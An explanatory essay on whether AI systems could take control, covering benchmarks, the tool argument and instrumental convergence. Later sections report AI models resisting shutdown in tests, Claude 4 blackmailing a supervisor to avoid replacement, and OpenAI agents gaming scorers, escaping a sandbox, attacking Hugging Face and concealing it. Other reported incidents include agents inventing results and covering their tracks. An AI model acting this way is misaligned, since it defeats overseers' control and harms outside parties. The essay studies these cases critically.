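Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. The file could pass this check without proving the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that an argument establishes the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. The checking program might also have a fault, or the file might contain code that makes it accept an invalid proof.

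The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of proofs, dealt with all of these in about a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the two communities ran the proof through several separate checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. They used an inert export so that hidden code in the original files could not interfere. According to the same article, the organisations then certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

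The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a version for a wider family of functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay it, and its president has pointed out that the prize rules predate AI. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. It ran to about 17 million lines until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*.

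According to Hindustan Times's summary of his account, Alpöge started from the method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting. The method needs a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many were needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. So a human chose the direction, and the machine then went beyond what he could follow. That is superhuman work on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859, but it isn't evidence that the machine sets its own research programme.

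Other claims from the same autumn have weaker support. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites a Guardian report that the effort involved 10,000 AI systems and $15 million. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many have Lean proofs, and that OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Until outsiders have checked these results, they remain the claims of a company with a commercial interest in them.

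Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because, unlike most work, it has proof checkers that reject wrong attempts with almost no effort. A system can therefore try thousands of wrong proofs before it finds a correct one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmark scores put models in order but don't show how much better one is than another. Going from 30% to 60% could be a small step or an enormous one. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, tries to solve this by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

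1. Collect tasks with clear success criteria that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do them as fast as possible, and average the times of those who succeed.
3. Run the model six times on each task in a suitable scaffold, and look for runs in which it cheated.
4. Fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task, and find the length at which that chance is 50%.

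The length found in the last step is the 50% *time horizon*. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model takes. The model is usually several times faster than a person.

The curve has the form p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task for a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h / 4^(1/β), which is a tiny fraction of h if β is small. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is almost eleven times the second, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

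The curve is this shallow because the length of a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average reaches 80% only when the tasks are so short that there are few it always fails. This partly supports a 2025 objection by Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, who praised the care that went into the tasks but thought it a mistake to define difficulty by human time. One of those tasks, writing a program to process payments, took experts nearly 24 hours on average, but that doesn't tell us how hard it should be for a machine.

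The trend has been steep all the same.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours | METR |
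| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |

The first four rows come from the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, so the value for Opus 4.5 differs from the earlier figure. In March, METR corrected an error in its calculations, so the recent values in those rows may be somewhat too high. Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, but METR notes that the rate depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

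The last row, from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), shows the limits of METR's method. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few were left by early 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. A few lucky or unlucky results could therefore change the task length it reports by days. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

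*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. If so, the horizon grew several hundredfold in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra.

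### The same models at work

Benchmark tasks are fully specified, with instructions and a scoring rule. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for the tasks their own researchers actually give to AI agents, and these rates differ from benchmark results.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

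In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Naam converts the company data into time horizons and finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, or by faults in software the agent relied on. His benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, or about nine hours and six hours.

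Naam gets those estimates from a rule of thumb, not from METR measurements. The rule links the time horizon to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, so his ratios compare one estimate with another. Using a measured value gives a smaller but still large gap. Early in 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

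Naam also says that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. OpenAI's own summary sounds much more impressive, but the two are compatible. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four percentages, using the midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. At that rate it doubles every five months, not much slower than on the benchmark. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The fit is very rough, especially for short tasks, because each month has just two points, but it suggests that agents now sometimes succeed at long tasks they used to fail, while their reliability on short ones has hardly improved.

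Believers in fast progress reply to Naam that exponential growth soon closes even a large gap, an argument he partly anticipates. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or some 20 months at one doubling every four months. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the blogger Hanania, who sides with Naam, quotes a critic who extrapolates the benchmark trends this way and concludes that very little time is left. The reply works only if horizons at work grow as fast as horizons on tests. On the rough figures above, they grow nearly as fast at 50% success, but not at 80%.

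Which success rate matters depends on how much damage a failure does. Someone who can check an agent's work quickly and try again gains a lot from a 50% success rate, which may be why the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at list prices. Where one mistake ruins the whole effort, even 80% is far too low. This would often be true for a machine trying to take power against resistance, because a failed attempt would alert the people it was trying to outwit.

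### Why tests flatter the machines

Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers, like the model, see each task for the first time. METR says that a new hire could do its two-hour tasks in two hours. An employee who already knows the project would be much faster, by up to ten times according to estimates Naam reports. Even a tenfold difference would still leave real work three to four times harder than the benchmark suggests.

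Unclear goals probably explain much of the rest. As Lee points out, people at work often have to find out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and adjust when the aim changes, and they may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. METR's testers chose tasks that a program could score, which leaves most of this out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences that METR acknowledged: the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten anyone. That goes too far, since the 50% rate on OpenAI's real tasks has risen along with the scores. But he is right that the test leaves out opponents and mistakes with serious consequences, and any struggle for power would involve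 both.

The benchmarks also measure just the skills that companies can best train by trial and reward, such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The same caution applies to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress at Anthropic was "very roughly" twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this finding rests on well-specified tests.

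METR tried to measure judgement directly in its November update. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's overview of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the best designs have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, and Claude Opus 5.5 was among the models that reached the higher grade. So judgement is improving as well, though nobody can yet say how fast, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

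Newer models don't necessarily improve in every way. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi found more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways (*AI #197*).

### Can language models get there at all?

Some sceptics, of whom Yann LeCun is the best known, think the remaining weaknesses are built into language models. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. For years he has said that they lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. He made the same point about the physical world in November, when he said that no car can drive itself in all conditions.

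In talks from 2023, LeCun also gave a mathematical argument that models should be unable to complete long tasks. If each piece of text a model produces has a chance e of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that n pieces all stay on course is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The time-horizon results let us test this argument. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If the risk of a fatal error were constant per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, and it would succeed on about 6% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon was actually 27 minutes, and METR's curve implies a success rate of about 31% on the longer tasks, although few tasks of that length were available to check this. The model was therefore less reliable on short tasks than the argument predicts and more reliable on long ones. Its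 failures seem to depend more on the kind of task than on the number of steps. One reason is that errors need not be fatal, since an agent can notice and correct a mistake, for example when a program it has written fails a test.

LeCun's point about memory has held up better. A model's weights are fixed while it is in use, so it doesn't learn a job over months as an employee does. A scaffold can save notes and feed them back to the model, which partly makes up for this. The missing context in the comparison with real work may reflect the same weakness.

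Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra is artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). His record is mixed. In his 2025 article he mocked a forecast that within 12 months AI would "do a reasonable job" on most of the messiest mental tasks longer than an hour, comparing it with the models' trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". Twelve months later, agents at OpenAI were completing only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so he was right to doubt the date. By October they were completing 46%, and the forecast no longer looked ridiculous. The models' spelling mistakes were weak evidence of how well they could do research, as one would expect if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence.

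It is also getting harder to say what would prove the sceptics wrong, because the systems that produced the results of 2026 owe part of their success to further training and to scaffolds, which sometimes include a proof checker. If such a system one day matched people at most mental work, LeCun could credit the additions, while his opponents could say that it was still a language model underneath. For the forecast of machine rule, whether the system counts as a language model matters less than whether the whole system can reliably carry out long, unclear and contested tasks. Published figures from OpenAI and Google show that in late 2026 it could not.

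## Are today's programs only tools?

Even a system that handled long, contested tasks well would threaten nobody if it only did what its users wanted. The argument for machine rule therefore needs its premise that machines will pursue aims their users do not share. Many sceptics reject this premise because they regard AI as a tool. The roboticist Rodney Brooks titled a 2014 blog post "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, praised the post for dispelling common myths about the AI of the time but thought it did not engage with Bostrom's claims.

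### Four things a tool might lack

People who call AI a tool may be denying that it has any of the following:

- *multi-step action*: it carries out a series of actions, each depending on the results of the last;
- *persistence*: when something blocks the way to its objective, it finds another way;
- *unassigned aims*: it works towards something that nobody told it to work towards;
- *an inner life*: it has experiences, and wants things as people do.

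| System | Multi-step action | Persistence | Unassigned aims | Inner life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, but only on and off | Hardly any | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, on the board | Intermediate ones | No sign of it |
| Chatbot | Little, since the user takes each next step | Within one answer | Some tendencies from training | Disputed |
| Model in a scaffold | Yes, for hours or days | Yes | Intermediate ones | Disputed |

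A thermostat acts all day, but it has only one response to every obstacle. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer. If the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same signal.

A chess program is persistent. For each move it could make, it works through the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on for many moves. It scores the position at the end of each sequence and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. If the opponent blocks an attack, the next search may turn up a different one. These steps are all arithmetic, and none requires the program to want to win.

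Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, uses the example of a chess program to show how programs can acquire aims that nobody gave them. The program adjusts how it scores positions by playing many fast games against itself and keeping the values that lead to wins. It may come to give high scores to certain positions with both rooks on the c-file, and it will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Getting the rooks to the c-file is an intermediate aim that serves the final aim the programmers chose, which is winning.

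A chatbot can pick up tendencies that nobody intended, such as flattery, when its training reinforces the answers people prefer. It stops after each answer, but the same model can work on a task for hours, despite setbacks, when other software keeps prompting it. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have experiences. The models' own statements can't settle this, because the models learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

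### No desires, no danger?

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of the tool argument in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and another book that The New York Review of Books published in October 2014. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer only manipulates symbols, which have meaning only for the people who use it.
2. It therefore has no consciousness, and without consciousness it can have no real beliefs, desires or motives.
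3. A machine without real motives can't set out on its own to destroy anyone.

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, Hibbard (2014) quotes Searle's verdict that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Levine notes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that, on this view, people can still misuse computers, just as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

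Searle built his case on a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese notes with Chinese notes. His answers may be perfect, but he understands none of them, and Searle thinks a computer is in the same position. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* gives a simpler example from the article, in which a computer adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4, but the output means nothing until a person interprets it.

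Philosophers have argued about the first two premises for decades. The third is much weaker, and Häggström attacks it while granting the others. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A computer that duplicated a person who plans to kill would then carry out the same plan, with or without real desires. Häggström calls the computer's version a "z-desire", with z for zombie, and points out that the distinction makes no difference to someone who loses to the computer at chess. The example of 2 and 2 has the same weakness. If the output opens an electronic lock, the door opens whether or not anyone interprets the output, even if only people can make it mean "four".

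Searle's argument does count against the popular fear that machines will rebel because they resent their owners or enjoy power. If machines have no feelings, they can't do either. But the serious arguments for a takeover don't rely on resentment.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that there can be a machine will. According to the University at Buffalo, their reason is that every AI application rests on human intentions, and even a program that produces random outputs does so because somebody intended it to. That is true, but it doesn't follow that programs do only what people intend. Someone who asks a computer for a random number intends to get a number, but not 7 in particular. Similarly, a company can intend its agents to pass a test without intending the steps they take to pass it.

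Riemer and Peter (2026) place the goals outside the model. This is a fair description of most uses, since the objective reaches the model as text from a user or a scaffold, and different text would give the same weights a different objective. It also helps people control the system, because they can read and change that text. But the whole system would carry out a takeover, so it matters little which part holds the goal. Training also leaves tendencies in the weights that no user put into the instructions.

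In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker said that if Musk really took the threat seriously, he would stop building self-driving cars, and that Musk wasn't worried about his cars deciding to "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks". *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker* (Morris, 2018) quotes Musk's reply that Pinker had confused narrow AI, such as a car, with general AI, which would have a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". Musk was right that we can learn little about a system designed for any job from a car designed for one. But he assumed the open-ended utility function, which more computing power would not provide. He and Pinker disagreed about whether developers will build a system that has one, or train one by accident.

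### Which kind of tool would be safe?

To take over, a machine would have to act in many steps and persist, because people would resist it. It wouldn't need an inner life. It wouldn't strictly need final aims that nobody gave it either, since a dictator could assign it the aim of ruling everyone, or it could take control as a means to some harmless-sounding end. But its aim would have to be large and lasting enough to make control worth having, and a request to repair a program normally doesn't give it such an aim. People who call AI a tool because it has no feelings may therefore be right, but that doesn't show that it is safe. An inability to persist would be a much better argument for safety, but agents can now persist.

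Developers could in principle leave persistence out. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (MIRI's name at the time). His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. A superintelligent tool would likewise calculate which action best served a goal and explain the result, and a person would decide whether to act on it.

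Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that users will pay for agents. Requiring a person to approve every step slows the system down, so a company that lets its AI act without approval will outcompete one that doesn't. He also argued that agents will be more capable, because a system that can choose its experiments and what to compute next learns more than one that only receives data.

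The market has so far favored agents, as Branwen predicted. OpenAI, for example, uses them heavily. A company can still apply a weaker form of Karnofsky's idea by letting an agent edit files freely but requiring a person's approval before it spends money or deletes anything. But approvals take the most time when an agent does the most work, which is also when they matter most.

### Does almost any goal favour power?

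The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom argue that if companies do build agents, even those with harmless goals could be dangerous. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sets out their reasoning. Essentially any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a brilliant machine could still pursue a pointless goal such as making paperclips. But machines with very different final goals will often share the same intermediate ones, a thesis called *instrumental convergence*. An agent that improves itself will be better at reaching its goal, and if it survives and keeps the same goal, it can continue working towards it. Bostrom adds that it will usually gain from having more resources. Even without malice, a machine that only calculated the digits of π could always use more computers, and people might get in its way or switch it off.

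In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to this argument that even if having resources would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because the money isn't worth the effort to him. If a machine's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring an empire first would only delay the delivery.

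He then tests the thesis with decision theory. A rational agent chooses the act A with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all possible worlds W. Here D(W) measures how well W would satisfy the agent's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent chooses A. Gallow supposes that nothing is known about what a superintelligent agent wants, so he draws the value of D at random and independently for each world, with the same average for all of them. He proves that the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If it has n acts to choose from, its chance of choosing any given one is at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 1 in 512 for ten acts.

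Gallow does find some biases. The agent is more likely to choose acts whose results are predictable. In many decisions it is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. In his simplest example, an agent that keeps its desires can later pick whichever of two outcomes it likes better, while one that changes them gets a fixed outcome. If all three values come from the same distribution, the fixed outcome is the best of the three a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires with a probability of two-thirds. For the same reason, it tends to choose acts that leave it more choices later. If it is offered five prizes on successive days and may take only one, it will pass up the first with a probability of four-fifths.

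An agent biased towards having more choices later won't necessarily try to survive, let alone rule. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. The bias makes it more likely to play. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of superintelligence. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. The 2025 paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

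*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's power to override a machine is a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal. It derives this from premises about agents that persist, without Gallow's random draw or any other assumption about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that the size of the disadvantage is an open question. The size matters because a slight disadvantage might give a machine no reason to fight human oversight.

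The random draw has another limitation, which Gallow acknowledges. Companies don't pick an agent's objectives at random. They train it to finish tasks, and an agent that is shut down halfway through a task nearly always fails it. This makes agents more likely to avoid shutdown than his model implies. But companies also train agents to follow instructions and avoid harm, which has the opposite effect.

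The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that machines will take over has to show that they will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that nothing else they value will outweigh that pursuit. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a similar objection, that these scenarios describe an agent with one overriding goal, while evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function.

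The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a well-known example of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to test drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave the right moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes. The test does show that the model could recognise the right answer in a conversation, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent will do after many failed attempts at a task, when it can act and a forbidden method is available.

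*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis. It concludes that the safety concern remains, but that critics of the thesis have changed what its defenders must show with evidence. Some evidence has been available since 2025.

### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, tested whether thirteen models would let themselves be shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the experiment, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Each model had to solve a list of mathematics problems and ran a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

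The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting, o3 resisted in 2% of runs, and Grok 4 in 72%. When they explained that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction."

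A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear about whether the mathematics or the shutdown took priority. It ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediately fetching the next problem as a failure to comply. Gemini complied in 7% of runs without advance warning and in 84% when told beforehand to allow the shutdown. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority and how to carry it out, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It complied just as reliably when told that a newer model would replace it. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model. In its reasoning, Gemini often treated the shutdown warning as a trick or as part of the puzzle.

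The team also moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This result is the most informative about motives, because a machine that valued its own survival should have resisted then too. The resistance therefore seems to come mostly from training models to finish tasks, and people on both sides of the argument largely accept this.

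They disagree about how reassuring it is. Under instrumental convergence, a program can resist shutdown because it would interrupt an unfinished task, even if the program doesn't value survival itself. That is roughly what happened here. The DeepMind result suggests that people can prevent the problem by stating their priorities clearly. But developers can do this only for conflicts they foresee, and the conflict in this experiment was obvious.

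Thorstad lists four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Palisade's results. No model would have caused significant harm by continuing, a single study of a single task supports no broad conclusion, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in the DeepMind test. These are good reasons, but a capable model still ignored a plain request in 72% of runs. That is worrying even if only one model does it, because that model could cause harm if its maker releases it.

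An unfinished task is a weaker explanation for the results of an Anthropic experiment. Researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a variant, the researchers assigned no goal and told the models that their replacement would share their goals. Most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others rejected what they had read about the replacement. The researchers could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. The scenario also resembles a thriller, and a system trained on human writing may simply have continued the plot.

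### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry, though nobody had scripted them to do so. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were meant to work alone in a sealed environment, but they found a way to communicate and got out onto the internet.

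Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the week of the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator without being programmed to, and issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that 688 agents took part in the attack itself.

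The agents first set out to cheat on the test. OpenAI had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and many concluded that theirs could not be done. In a summary of the investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. METR's investigators traced the agents' attack on Hugging Face mainly to this effort to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers.

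Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test, but nearly all of them joined in anyway. At least one called the activity malicious and stayed out. The agents often tried to hide what they were doing. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent that reasoned "We should obey collective" before running an experiment that would make it fail its own test. Others wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm.

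OpenAI's own report, released at the same time, covers two months instead of one week, but in less depth. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the report calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The agents had been leaving notes for one another since training runs in May and had also gained access to some of OpenAI's own computers.

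METR's account is the most detailed available, but it has limits. OpenAI set the terms, restricted the inquiry to a single week and gave the three investigators six days on its premises. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called its analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations, and the investigators were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than any statement about why the agents sent them.

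Smaller cases suggest that this wasn't an isolated event. In May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those agents invented results or tried to cover their tracks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of the runs. Neither count shows how often this happens in ordinary use, because METR's covers only known cases and the institute's comes from tests.

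### Bad security or a runaway objective?

One interpretation of the Hugging Face incident is that the people who ran the test were to blame. They set impossible tasks, lowered the safeguards and used an environment that leaked. They had also failed to stop the agents' communication, which had begun two months earlier. On this view, the agents were dangerous tools used carelessly, and the remedy is better engineering. The claims about OpenAI's mistakes all appear to be correct.

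The other reading is that the agents recognised the limits and exceeded them to pursue their objective. Ambiguous instructions can't easily explain why agents continued an attack they had noted was out of scope, or why they concealed it. OpenAI also found agents cheating on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one about a protein database and one about a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads Palisade, took this as a sign that the problem may have a deeper cause than a single faulty test.

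Both readings can be true. Weak security let the agents get out, and their persistence explains why they tried. A simple tool such as a thermostat would not have attacked anyone, however weak the security. The second reading matters more for the tool argument because it describes a system that forms intermediate aims against its makers' wishes and acts on them for days. In that limited sense, the premise about unshared aims is already true of some systems.

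Neither reading shows that the agents had a final aim of their own. As far as anyone can tell, they were still trying to get a good result on the test, as OpenAI had set them to do. Their "sacrifices" are evidence against a drive for individual survival, and may only be an efficient way for many copies of a model to get a result for the group. Their emotional language is no better evidence of an inner life than a chatbot's talk of feelings. There is also no sign that the agents wanted lasting control over Hugging Face or anything else.

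Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She knows the evidence better than almost anyone, but the percentage is an impression, and it combines the agents' motives with the separate question of whether actions like these could ever give them control. The biggest unknown about their motives is how they were trained. If training rewarded successful cheating, better training may remove the behaviour, but removing it will be much harder if it arises whenever a capable agent pursues a hard goal. METR has asked that independent researchers be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data, which is probably the only way to find out.

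## Can AI systems improve themselves fast enough?

Training agents to behave better takes time. How much time developers have depends on whether machines will improve themselves quickly, which is the argument's fourth premise.

The five-year prediction relies heavily on AI systems improving themselves fast enough. On real research tasks at OpenAI, the 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task by human working time that agents complete half the time, was very roughly two and a quarter hours in October 2026 and was doubling about every five months. At that pace, it would take about four years to reach projects that take a person a working year, and agents would still fail at half of them. That would leave about a year for machines to become reliable, surpass people at everything else and gain control of the world. People who expect all this by 2031 therefore usually expect AI to take over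 AI research and speed up progress.

### The last invention

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

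Good showed why a series of better machines might begin, but not how fast the machines would improve. If each machine has more difficulty designing its successor than the previous one had, progress could slow down instead of accelerating. The series could also begin earlier than he supposed, because a machine that is good at AI research can help build its successor without surpassing people at law or surgery.

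Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name *singularity* for this event in 1993, because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 is still about four years away.

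OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This makes it hard to accept the July 2026 claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the singularity was already under way, at least in Good's or Vinge's sense. Researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage said they had developed certain solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

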